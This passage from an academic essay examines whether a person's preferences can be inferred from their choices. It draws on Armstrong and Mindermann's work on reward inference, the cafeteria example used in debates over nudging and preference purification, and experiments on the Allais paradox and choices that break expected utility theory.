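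The comparison with Hume's is-ought gap fits only part of the problem. Whether someone wants cake is a fact about her psychology. If we cannot infer it from her choices, that may be only because choices are incomplete evidence. Hume treated people's ultimate ends as facts about human sentiment. The observer makes a claim about what ought to be when he says that she chose badly by her own standards, or when he decides that an assistant should promote one of her inclinations rather than another.

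This affects how we should understand the conclusion that inference requires normative assumptions. To find out how probable a policy is for someone with a given reward function, the observer has to average over the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summing over all planners p

The last term is how common each planner is, and the calculation can't be done without it. Watching her never changes the relative probabilities of compatible pairs, because they all predict the same behaviour. The observer therefore needs an assumption that doesn't come from her behaviour, but it need not be a value judgement. "People rarely aim for the worst option" looks like an ordinary claim about psychology, which evidence other than behaviour might support. "What she decides a week ahead counts for more than what she does on the night" is harder to treat as a psychological claim.

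*Normative assumptions: regret*, a follow-up to the formal argument, goes further and says these assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function. On this view, no independent fact makes them correct, although we can still ask whether a definition matches our considered judgement. One reader commented that this seems to presuppose moral anti-realism. Someone who thinks there is already a fact about what the woman wants would call an assumption correct if it leads the observer to that fact.

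### Agreement, speech and brains

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, for example, rather than a preference for paying more after seeing a high number. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they did not derive from behaviour alone.

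This reply allows for a practical solution in which an assistant could use the assumptions that people share. But people share some assumptions much more widely than others, and they agree least when several accounts of a person are plausible, which is when an observer most needs agreement. Nobody believes the anti-rational reading of the cake eater, but human judges split almost evenly over whether a walker who visited the donut store twice preferred donuts. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

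Asking the woman what she wants helps the observer only if he assumes something about when to believe her, because her answers are already part of her policy. *Normative assumptions: regret* gives the example of a person who says he is happy when he receives a sword, or unhappy when he receives a phone instead. If we assume that such statements are accurate, we can conclude he prefers the sword. Even so, he may be anti-rational. He might want the sword and want to hide that he does, but be so bad at lying that he tells the truth.

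Further evidence makes the anti-rational reading less plausible. If he also goes out of his way to get the sword, that reading needs a separate failure to explain each thing he does, which makes it more complicated. So a preference for simple explanations can be useful once the observer has made some assumption about speech. But the assumption is not always true, since someone who has just unwrapped a present in front of the aunt who chose it will say he likes it whether or not he does. *Normative assumptions* considers using everything people say as evidence and runs into the same difficulty, because people sometimes lie or mislead. If the observer has to list every occasion when people are insincere, his assumption is no longer simple.

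Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can distinguish between explanations of the same choice. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens could beat. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have calculated that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be in love with him and want him to win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the four tens. Her goals in the two cases are opposite, but in both she reasons well from her estimate of his hand.

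If we could inspect the procedure she follows, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half. This would suggest that she wants the money. If it instead estimated the chance from Bob's manner and called when the chance was below a half, that would suggest she wants Bob. But to draw either conclusion, we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning. A computer program may contain a variable with that name, though the name could be misleading. In a brain, someone has to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

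In a comment to Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a further rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from it. This is right if "help" means settling what someone believes and prefers without interpretation, but brain data could still make some interpretations much less credible. If the woman's brain responded to cake as other people's brains respond to food they enjoy, the claim that she hates it would need a much more elaborate defence.

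### Charity in interpretation

Donald Davidson had already considered a similar problem about language in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). He imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language and can observe only which sentences she accepts as true, and when. What she accepts depends both on what her words mean and on what she believes, so the interpreter can make almost any translation fit by attributing strange enough beliefs to her. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is for the interpreter to assume that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, and then work out what her words mean. He later argued that understanding anyone requires this assumption.

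In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and language. Lewis proposed several constraints, including that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that they should be the ones a person ought to have after a life like his. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he explained that the first constraint is not enough. Perverse combinations of beliefs and desires can fit a person's behaviour as well as ordinary ones do, so interpreters also need presumptions about what people are likely to believe and want.

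The principle of charity rules out the anti-rational cake eater, since she would be wrong about everything she does. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, charity is a normative assumption, or a set of them. Davidson and Lewis therefore agree with them that behaviour is not enough, but see this as a normal feature of understanding people. Davidson and Lewis's position also implies that wanting something may partly consist in being best interpreted as wanting it, in which case an observer who uses charity is not guessing at a hidden fact.

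Charity is less useful for choosing between readings that all make sense. The man who stays at home may be misinformed, weak-willed or indifferent to his health, and any of these would explain his choice. An interpreter who expects people to want what they ought to want will tend to say that the man values his health but fails to act on it. The interpreter would be wrong if the man doesn't care about his health.

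When a person's whole policy is already known, an interpreter also cannot test a charitable reading of that person by how well it predicts. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means treating something as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with a "preference stance", whose purpose is to find out what people want so that someone can satisfy it. That purpose remains even when the whole policy is known.

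### The same problem with rational people

Economists found a related problem in models of people who make no mistakes. Even if an observer knows a person's beliefs, how much she discounts the future, and that she maximizes her expected rewards, her behaviour does not determine her reward function. Rawat and Rust trace this result to several earlier papers, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

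Suppose two men each decide every week whether to exercise. Exercising makes a man fit the following week, and not exercising makes him unfit. The first man gets a reward of 5 in every week he is fit, but loses 2 in every week he exercises because of the effort. The second enjoys exercise and does not care about being fit. Both value a reward next week at 0.9 of the same reward this week.

| | Reward for exercising | Reward for staying in |
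|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit: a week when he is fit | 3 | 5 |
| Wants to be fit: a week when he is unfit | −2 | 0 |
| Enjoys exercise: any week | 2.5 | 0 |

For the first man, exercise brings 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 next week and a loss of 2 now, a net value of 2.5. For the second man, exercise itself is worth 2.5. If both choose by the noisy choice formula with a rationality coefficient of 1, they each exercise in 92 per cent of weeks, whether or not they are fit at the time. The first man exercises as a means to an end and the second for its own sake, but watching them under these conditions would never show the difference.

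The general rule is that an observer can take any reward function r, choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and construct another reward function that produces the same behaviour:

new reward = r(state, action) + discount × expected h(next state) − h(state)

Setting h to 5 for being fit and 0 for being unfit turns the first man's rewards into the second man's. Rawat and Rust also describe a trivial solution that always fits perfectly, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This just restates the person's behaviour as a set of wants, as does the reading on which the woman wanted to post her letter to the wrong address.

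A common remedy is to assume that the reward for one action is known in every state. An economist who sets the reward for staying in at 0 will get a unique answer, but he will conclude that both men enjoy exercise, which is wrong about the first. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". The assumption is easier to defend in some cases. In Lee and colleagues' study of serialized fiction, readers who stopped reading got nothing further from the story, so zero was a natural value. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win each game, and could then infer what the players believed about their serves.

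Some predictions do not depend on which reward function is right. If the gym introduced a fee worth 1 unit, the net value of exercise would fall to 1.5 for both men, and they would cut back equally. But if a pill kept people fit whether or not they exercised, the first man would have little reason to go to the gym, while the second would still go. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that we can identify a person's rewards, up to a constant, by observing the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences.

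This remedy assumes that the men plan well and understand what has changed. Rawat and Rust note that there is relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who do not optimize, or on telling whether they fail because of bad planning or irrational beliefs.

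## The cafeteria diner who takes whatever comes first

When people do not optimize, behavioural economists have mostly tried to reconstruct the preferences those people would have acted on without reasoning errors. Köszegi and Rabin did this for gamblers by working out what a bettor would choose if she knew the true odds. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the general approach preference purification. It works only if a definite preference remains once the errors are removed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that there may not be one, and their main example is a man choosing his lunch.

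### Someone has to arrange the counter

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the example in a 2003 article and opened their book *Nudge* (2008) with it. In the book, Carolyn runs the cafeterias of a large city school system and has found that people take more of a dish when she displays it prominently. She has to put the dishes in some order, and any order will affect what people eat.

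In the 2003 article, the director could choose the order she thinks will make customers best off, or she could try to give them what they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein reject the second policy as incoherent, because what customers choose depends on the order she has yet to set. They conclude that a well-meaning director has to aim at her customers' good. She can do so without removing any dish by changing how the dishes are presented, which they call a nudge.

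Thaler and Sunstein add that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", so Carolyn cannot simply apply her own views on diet. But she also cannot infer her customers' judgements from what they take, because that changes with the display. Thaler and Sunstein appeal instead to a demanding kind of informed preference. They say people choose badly when they make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

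Infante and colleagues find an unsupported assumption in Thaler and Sunstein's standard. Thaler and Sunstein start by claiming that customers have no settled preference between the dishes, but their standard works only if those customers would have one when reasoning perfectly. If the order of the dishes also swayed perfect reasoners, Carolyn could not use their choices to decide the order.

In some cases the assumption is harmless. Competing energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers are making a mistake, because anyone can rank the tariffs by what they cost. Cake and fruit have no such ranking, and neither do many other things that people value differently in different settings. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee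 mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. Already owning a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment does not show whether the first group valued it too little or the second group too much.

### SuperReasoner has lunch

Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently, and would pay a little extra to get it. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory, and knows everything in every publication and database. He is otherwise just like Joe, with the same feelings and inclinations. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, Joe really prefers whatever SuperReasoner would choose. Would SuperReasoner choose the same dish from both displays?

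He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank them, he also has to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and more information would not settle that. Infante and colleagues know of no argument, in behavioural economics or the theory of rational choice, that there must be a procedure for settling it. Suppose he thinks it through, ranks neither dish above the other and, like Joe, still feels inclined towards the one at the front. If he follows that inclination, he has not miscalculated, overlooked anything or chosen something he judged worse. Infante and colleagues conclude that he breaks no principle of sound reasoning, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

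Hausman's definition of preference allows for this. For him, a preference is a ranking that takes account of everything a person thinks relevant to how much she values the options. SuperReasoner has no such ranking of the cake and the fruit, and he picks one because he wants lunch. His reasoning would be at fault if he judged the cake better than the fruit when it is at the front and worse when it is at the back, because a cake's position should not affect its value. But he makes neither judgement, and Hausman himself denies that sound reasoning always produces a ranking.

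Infante and colleagues argue that requiring a rational person to fill such gaps would not help Carolyn. SuperReasoner would have to adopt a preference, arbitrarily if necessary, and stick to it, but Carolyn wants to know what Joe prefers, and Joe never had the preference that SuperReasoner made up to satisfy a rule. They also reject the familiar argument that people with gaps in their preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves them poorer. A person who refuses every trade cannot be exploited this way, even though no stable ranking of the goods explains what she does.

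They also draw on the economist Michael Bacharach, who studied how people describe their options to themselves. Joe may see a choice between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back" one day, and between "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back" another. His choices conflict only if we treat the cake at the front and the cake at the back as the same thing, and decision theory does not specify which things to treat as the same. This argument is less persuasive than the one about weighing health against enjoyment, because most diners would agree that a slice of cake is the same wherever it stands.

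The SuperReasoner example shows that removing errors may not leave a stable preference, but it does not show how often this happens. If cream made Joe ill, SuperReasoner would take the fruit however the food was displayed. Carolyn would have to study real diners to find out how many are close to indifferent.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues suggest that economists expect a stable preference because they assume, without saying so, that each person contains an inner rational agent. This agent reasons perfectly and has a complete and consistent ranking of the options. A psychological shell surrounds it, supplying it with information, doing its calculations and carrying out its decisions. When the person is inattentive, the agent gets poor information. When her cognitive abilities are limited, the calculations go wrong, and when she lacks self-control, she does not do what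 the agent decided. Purification is then an attempt to recover the agent's ranking despite the shell's errors. In reward learning terms, the agent supplies the reward function and the shell is the faulty part of the planner.

They object that psychologists have found nothing like this agent. Daniel Kahneman pointed out in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do, but the model explains only the inconsistent ones. Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the rational agent with the slow, reflective system that some psychologists distinguish from a fast, automatic one. They say the slow system evolved later, as an addition to a system that could already guide action, so we have no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

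They accept a more modest practice that they call regularisation. An economist who maps unemployment needs a home address for every job seeker, but some people have two homes and others have none. She assigns each person one address by some rule, without claiming that the person really lives there. Carolyn could likewise assign Joe a stable ranking of dishes to help her plan. But she could not then claim that choices conflicting with this ranking were mistakes, or that her display helps him choose better.

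### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. As DesRoches recounts in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Hausman's Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These ordinary facts about him suggest that he prefers fruit even on days when he takes cake.

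Infante and colleagues respond by adding that Joe also cares about life's small pleasures. He admires resolve, but he thinks there is a place for spontaneity, so at each lunch he has to decide which the occasion calls for. His decision depends on what he notices. In the cafeteria it is the cake, and in front of the mirror it is his waist. Hausman can conclude that Joe really prefers fruit only by trusting Joe's judgment in front of the mirror over his judgment in the cafeteria.

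The two sides describe different people. Hausman's conclusion is reasonable, and doesn't require an inner agent, if Joe regrets every slice of cake and never defends one afterwards. But if he defends the cake at lunch and favours the fruit in the evening, someone has to decide which judgement counts. In both cases the evidence comes from his regrets and opinions as well as his choices.

A defender of purification could also avoid any claim about how preferences arise. On the philosopher John Broome's account of rationality, a person is rational if his attitudes fit together, however he came to have them. We could then define Joe's purified preferences as those he would have if his attitudes fit together but were otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. Suppose he intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires taking fruit instead of cake, and knows that the choice is his,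 yet intends to take cake. If we replace that intention with an intention to take fruit, his attitudes fit together.

However, Joe's attitudes would also fit together if he made a different single change and gave up his intention to stay healthy. That might create new conflicts, for example with a gym membership he is glad to pay for. If it doesn't, the observer needs a reason from outside Joe's own attitudes to choose between the two changes, such as the general fact that health is good for people. The definition also helps little if Joe has no view about health, because a coherent version of him could rank either dish first.

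A further question is why satisfying preferences Joe does not actually have should benefit him. One answer draws on Hausman's view that preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person, since hypothetical preferences can be evidence too.

### A hundred lunches

DesRoches looks at what Joe eats over time instead of at a single lunch. Joe has what DesRoches calls a value commitment to his health if health motivates him, he thinks he has good reasons to pursue it, and his attitude is stable across settings. Joe's values-based preferences are the ones he expresses when he acts on a plan that fits this commitment.

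Suppose Joe will eat 100 lunches. Each time he is at the counter, he prefers cake now and fruit at all the other lunches. If he acts on this each time, he will eat 100 slices of cake, even though he would always rather have 100 pieces of fruit. DesRoches argues that Joe does better by his own standards if he is resolute, meaning that he adopts a plan and sticks to it at the counter. He could instead guard against temptation, for instance by drinking a litre of water beforehand to dull his craving, but then he would get the fruit with added discomfort.

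Joe could eat 99 pieces of fruit and one slice of cake and still be following a healthy plan. He may also reconsider and drop the plan, or depart from it when his desire is strong enough. DesRoches takes the test for whether a desire is strong enough from the philosopher David Gauthier. Joe may act on a desire if, at the time, he would be willing to act on every desire of equal strength.

Even if Carolyn knew about Joe's commitment, she would therefore not know whether he should have fruit today. DesRoches acknowledges this and warns economists not to put too much weight on true preferences. The account also applies only to people who have a relevant commitment, and DesRoches leaves it to economists to identify them. A diner who takes whatever comes first and never thinks about it has no such commitment for Carolyn to support.

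### Why the first dish is attractive

These replies treat the effect of position as having a single cause, but it could have several. The cake may hide the fruit, so Joe does not know there is any. He may think the cafeteria puts its freshest food first. He may be in a hurry and take whatever he reaches first. Or he may see all the food, like two dishes equally, and take the one that comes first.

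Purification works well if Joe overlooked the fruit or was wrong about what is fresh, because we can ask what he would take if he had noticed the fruit and known what was fresh. If he was in a hurry, he made no mistake, since reaching the cake quickly was one of its advantages. If he had no preference between the two and position decided, removing the influence of position still leaves him with no preference.

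Carolyn could test which cause is at work by posting a full menu at the entrance or announcing that she chose the order at random. Customers who then stop following the order were probably missing something or relying on a false belief. Those who keep following it are more like SuperReasoner, unless they ignored the notice.

### Counting only choices that do not conflict

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, presents a criterion that he developed with Antonio Rangel and that does not refer to hidden preferences at all. It ranks x above y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. In their framework, a choice situation consists of a menu X and an ancillary condition d, which is a feature of the situation that may affect what she chooses but that the observer treats as irrelevant to her welfare. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation.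 The criterion is then:

x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) whose menu contains both x and y

Bernheim suggests testing whether something is an ancillary condition by imagining that the observer chooses on the person's behalf. A car stays red whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. How hungry someone is while choosing depends on who is choosing, so it is an ancillary condition, but how hungry she will be when she eats belongs to the option. By this test, a dish's position on the counter is an ancillary condition. Bernheim accepts that other people may make this distinction differently.

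Suppose Carolyn serves cake, fruit and soup. Display A puts them in the order cake, fruit, soup, and display B in the order fruit, cake, soup. On some days one dish has run out. Joe always takes the first dish he comes to.

| Dishes available | Joe's choice in display A | Joe's choice in display B |
|---|---|---|
| Cake and fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| Cake and soup | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit and soup | Fruit | Fruit |
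| All three | Cake | Fruit |

Cake and soup are both available in the four situations in the second and fourth rows. Joe doesn't take soup in any of them, so cake is better for him than soup. The third and fourth rows show in the same way that fruit is better than soup. Cake and fruit are both available in the first and fourth rows, where he takes cake in display A and fruit in display B, so neither is better than the other under the criterion. Carolyn learns that she should not give Joe soup, but to choose between the two displays, she needed to know whether cake or fruit is better for him.

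The result for soup also depends on which displays the observer considers. Joe takes whatever comes first, and soup came last in both displays. If Carolyn tried a third display with soup at the front, he would take soup, and the criterion would no longer rank any of the dishes. A diner who dislikes soup would make the same choices as Joe in displays A and B but would not take the soup in the third. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, notes that the criterion often ranks few options and ranks fewer as observations accumulate.

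Bernheim defends leaving some pairs of options unranked. If Carolyn declared that fruit was better for Joe than cake, she would overrule the choice he made in display A. Bernheim and Rangel showed that any criterion that ranks more pairs than theirs must overrule some choice in this way. Their criterion also applies to people who have no underlying preferences, such as someone who chooses by going through a checklist.

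The criterion can even handle some choices that go round in a circle. In Bernheim's example, a person takes *a* when offered *a* and *b*, *b* when offered *b* and *c*, *c* when offered *a* and *c*, and *a* when offered all three. She never takes *b* when *a* is available, or *c* when *b* is available, so *a* is better than *b* and *b* is better than *c*. But *a* and *c* are unranked, because she has chosen each when she could have had the other. By the same reasoning, an option may still be the best one on a menu even though the person never takes it from that menu. For example, someone may choose strawberry jam over any other single flavour and over taking nothing, but leave without jam when there are thirty flavours. The criterion then allows either that taking nothing is best for him or that he was overwhelmed and strawberry is best.

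Bernheim would exclude choices if there is evidence that the person processed the facts incorrectly. Suppose the cake stand in display A hid the fruit whenever both dishes were out. Carolyn could then discard the choices in the left-hand column of the first and fourth rows. In the remaining situations, Joe never takes cake when fruit is available, so fruit is better than cake and cake is better than soup. This result depends on evidence about what Joe could see, which his choices alone do not provide. If he saw the fruit, Carolyn has no grounds under this criterion for discarding any of his choices.

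### Asking for more options, or asking Joe

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of purification, has proposed judging economic arrangements by the options people have instead of by their preferences. His opportunity criterion, published in 2004, applies whether or not people choose consistently. The two displays offer Joe the same dishes, so neither is better by this standard, but removing the cake would make things worse. Economists usually advise an imagined planner who wants to make people better off, but Infante and colleagues suggest addressing citizens instead. A citizen may know that her choices depend on context and still want public officials to respect them.

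This is a plausible reason for Carolyn not to ban cake, but it doesn't help her decide where to put it. It is also hard to apply when someone arranges the context to exploit people. A baker who puts his best cakes in the window and a shop that uses scent to change its customers' moods both influence choices without removing any options. Most people would object more to the scent, and the number of options doesn't explain why.

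Ferreira proposes asking people which of their choices they stand by. A choice is confirmed if, when her welfare is being evaluated, the person says she would want herself to repeat it. In his example, Norah chooses an apple for the following week, but when the day comes she chooses a Snickers bar. A week later, an observer asks her about the choices, and she says she would want herself to choose the Snickers in either situation. Ferreira concludes that the Snickers is better for her at that time, by her own judgment. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does not rank the two snacks, and an observer who trusts cool deliberation would probably have picked the apple.

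Norah's change of mind is based on an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. Of the participants who had chosen a healthy snack a week ahead, between 62 and 82 per cent, depending on how hungry they were at each stage, switched to an unhealthy one when they could choose again on the day. Ferreira also cites evidence that people can distinguish what they would choose from what they would want themselves to choose. Benjamin and colleagues asked 929 people for both answers in hypothetical choices, such as between a job with more sleep and one with more pay. The two answers differed in 28 per cent of 7,302 cases.

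A customer like Hausman's Joe would confirm the fruit and disown the cake, so Carolyn could direct her nudges at him and others who say the same, as Ferreira suggests doing for smokers who want to quit. But the Joe who takes whatever comes first might say he would happily repeat both choices. Even a definite answer could depend on whether Carolyn asks him at the counter or in front of a mirror. Ferreira acknowledges that framing, dishonesty and strategy can distort what people report, and regards confirmed choices as a fallible guide.

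These approaches disagree about three principles that Joe's lunches cannot test. The first is that his welfare ranking should come from his own choices. At a minimum, a dish he never chooses over another cannot be better for him, and a dish he always chooses over another must be. The second is that the ranking should not change with the display. The third is that whatever he chooses in a given display is better for him in that display. If Joe chose the same dish every time, the second and third principles would follow from the first. But since he switches, the third makes cake better for him in display A and fruit better in display B, which the second rules out.

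Thaler and Sunstein keep the second principle and give up the third. Sugden respects whatever Joe chooses and gives up the search for a stable ranking. Bernheim and Rangel can keep both by ranking dishes only where Joe's choices are consistent. Each makes a normative assumption, and anyone who uses their methods should state it.

Another option is to weaken the third principle and trust a choice only if the person knows what influenced it. Carolyn would then put up a sign explaining that people tend to take the first dish. If Joe reads it, shrugs and still takes the first dish, she has more reason to respect his choice. But the sign would not be enough for someone who knows that the display affects him and wishes it did not.

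### What Joe wants when position is set aside

If we ask Joe, as Hume might, why he took the cake, he may say that it was the first thing he saw. If we ask why he wanted the first thing he saw, he will probably have no answer. Hume's man has no further answer about pain either, but he avoids pain wherever he finds it, whereas Joe would not cross the street for a dish because it was at the front of a counter. Most diners do not want the first dish for its position as an ultimate end. Nor do they have a derivative desire for that position, unless they are in a hurry or think the first dish is fresher. The assumption that Joe does not care about a dish's position for its own sake is therefore among the safest an observer can make about him.

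His taking whichever dish comes first does not tell her which one he prefers. Cake gives him pleasure, and fruit protects his health and so spares him pain, but she needs to know how much each of these ends matters to him. We can write v for how much more he values the cake than the fruit, apart from position, and s for the extra pull of being first. He takes the cake in display A if v + s is positive and the fruit in display B if v − s is negative. If he does both, v must lie between −s and s, so it could be positive, negative or zero.

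If Joe's choices are noisy, an observer who makes stronger assumptions can infer more about what he wants. Suppose he takes cake on 90 per cent of days with display A and 20 per cent of days with display B. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the noisy choice formula gives v + s = 2.20 and v − s = −1.39. So v is about 0.4, which means he would take cake 60 per cent of the time if position had no effect. Infante and colleagues discuss a more elaborate model of this kind by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer. In that model, consumers give too much weight to whichever features stand out, and an economist who observes enough choices can recover the weights consumers would otherwise have used.

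The calculation assumes that being first helps both dishes equally, but cream cake may gain more than an apple from being seen close up. If being first adds 2.4 to the cake and 1.19 to the fruit, the same choices imply that v is −0.2, so Joe prefers fruit. The observer cannot tell from these two displays which assumption is right.

DesRoches reports an experiment that Hausman suggested to avoid this problem. Carolyn could display both dishes equally prominently, give equal nutritional information about each, and see which one most people take. If nearly everyone took fruit, that would be good evidence that most of them prefer it. If they split evenly, some might have a settled preference for one dish or the other while others chose on a whim, and she would have to watch the same people repeatedly to tell them apart. Infante and colleagues could also object that an equal display is just another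 context, and that we would need a reason to treat what people choose there as what they really want.

Hume might have said that Joe wants both pleasure and health however Carolyn arranges the display, and that the position of the cake changes only how strongly the pleasure moves him. Cake at the front of the counter is the kind of near object that excites what Hume called a violent passion. To say that Joe has made a mistake, we would still have to know whether the cake moves him too much at the front or too little at the back.

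## Inconsistent choices between lotteries

Joe's lunch choices conflict with one another only if cake at the front of a counter counts as the same option as cake at the back. Lotteries are easier to describe, because an experimenter can state every prize and its exact probability. Economists also have a precise theory of which choices between lotteries are consistent. People violate it in predictable ways, either because they make errors or because they want something the theory leaves out.

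### A sure $23 or a chance of $30

Many people choose $23 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $30, although the lottery pays $24 on average. But when both chances are cut to a fifth of their size, leaving a 20 per cent chance of $23 or a 16 per cent chance of $30, some of the same people choose the chance of $30. Economists call this the common ratio effect, because the ratio between the two chances is the same in both choices.

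The switch breaks expected utility theory, the standard theory of bets, which weights the utility of each prize by its chance. If we give winning nothing a utility of zero, her first choice implies that

u($23) > 0.8 × u($30)

Multiplying both sides by 0.2 gives

0.2 × u($23) > 0.16 × u($30)

She should therefore also take the 20 per cent chance of $23. Caution about risk cannot explain the switch, because the theory represents caution through u, and the calculation works for any u.

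She has broken the independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Here the third lottery is a certainty of winning nothing. To see the rule's appeal, suppose the second choice begins with a draw that leaves her with nothing 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise, she faces the original choice between $23 and an 80 per cent chance of $30. Her decision matters only if she reaches that choice, so it is hard to see why the draw should change it.

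### Savage changes his mind

Leonard Savage, whose method of deriving probabilities from bets troubled Aumann, broke a closely related rule of his own. In May 1952 he presented his axioms at a conference in Paris. Over lunch, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose one from each of two pairs of hypothetical gambles. Savage later described the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and prizes in dollars.

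| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Allais had given Savage only the overall probabilities. He preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because he did not want to risk a certain fortune. He also preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because a 10 per cent chance of winning seemed nearly as good as an 11 per cent chance and the prize was much larger. Expected utility theory does not allow these two preferences together. If Gamble 1 is better than Gamble 2, then 0.11 × u($500,000) must exceed 0.1 × u($2,500,000), which makes Gamble 3 better than Gamble 4.

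When Savage set the gambles out by ticket, he noticed that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice. On the first eleven tickets, both pairs offer a choice between $500,000 outright and a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the $500,000 outright, so he switched his second choice to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his original answer.

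Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, ask what kind of error this was. Savage's only explanation was an example. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. The extra $93.85 seems small beside the price of the car. Similarly, a 10 per cent chance seems close to 11 per cent, but a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing seems much worse than no risk. Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage never explains why only one way of making the comparison is correct.

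Savage's axioms did not determine which choice he should revise either. They required his two choices to be consistent, and he could also have achieved this by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He decided between the two revisions based on his preference for the outright gift. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that a person can sensibly revise his own preferences in this way, using a form of reasoning that seems right to him. But they deny that this supports economists who claim to identify other people's errors. An economist who saw only Savage's first answers would have known that they conflicted, but not which one to correct.

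Savage may also have had no error to correct. Someone who picks Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain half a million dollars, whereas someone who picks Gamble 4 and wins nothing probably expected to win nothing. If Savage wanted to avoid the first experience for its own sake, then "nothing" was a worse outcome in Gamble 2 than in Gamble 4, and his original choices may have served his ends well. But if we can redescribe outcomes whenever choices conflict, no choices will ever count as inconsistent.

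### Asking people which rules they accept

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, put 110 people, mostly undergraduates, in a position like Savage's. They first showed participants six rules of consistent choice, including independence, as diagrams with coloured circles in place of lotteries. For each rule, participants could either have the experimenters apply it to a later choice or make that choice themselves. For example, if someone accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would give her A rather than C without asking.

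On average, about 85 per cent of participants accepted each rule. To check that participants were not just accepting any rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that picks C over A in the same circumstances. Only 11 per cent accepted these.

Participants then chose between lotteries that had led people to break these rules in earlier studies. Of those who had accepted independence, 75 per cent broke it. Across all the rules, people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not.

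Finally, the experimenters showed participants each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. Participants could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or change nothing. In 47 per cent of cases they changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13 per cent they gave up the rule and kept their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choices in the 47 per cent as mistakes, because participants had more information when they saw the rule and their choices together.

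This is better evidence than a conflict between two choices, because the participants themselves decided what to correct. But it does not settle the question about Savage. Nielsen and Rehbeck say they do not know whether participants had been inattentive at first or wanted their choices to be logically consistent once someone pointed out that they weren't. In a shorter online experiment on independence, people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to follow the rule. This result is only suggestive, but we would not expect it if careful thought led people to revise.

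In another 37 per cent of cases, participants still accepted the rule but kept the choices that broke it. Some may have lost interest by then. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) considers the possibility that some people regard their violations as rational and keep them on purpose, in which case expected utility theory may be the wrong standard for judging their choices.

### Three ways a choice can fail

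In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested three methods an observer could use to identify bad choices without relying on people to correct themselves. Their experiments involved more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information and objectives as the person, and who optimized perfectly, would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake. Someone who rounds off numbers to save effort may be acting sensibly, even though a planner who could do the sum without effort would choose better for her.

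They write the best choice as the solution to

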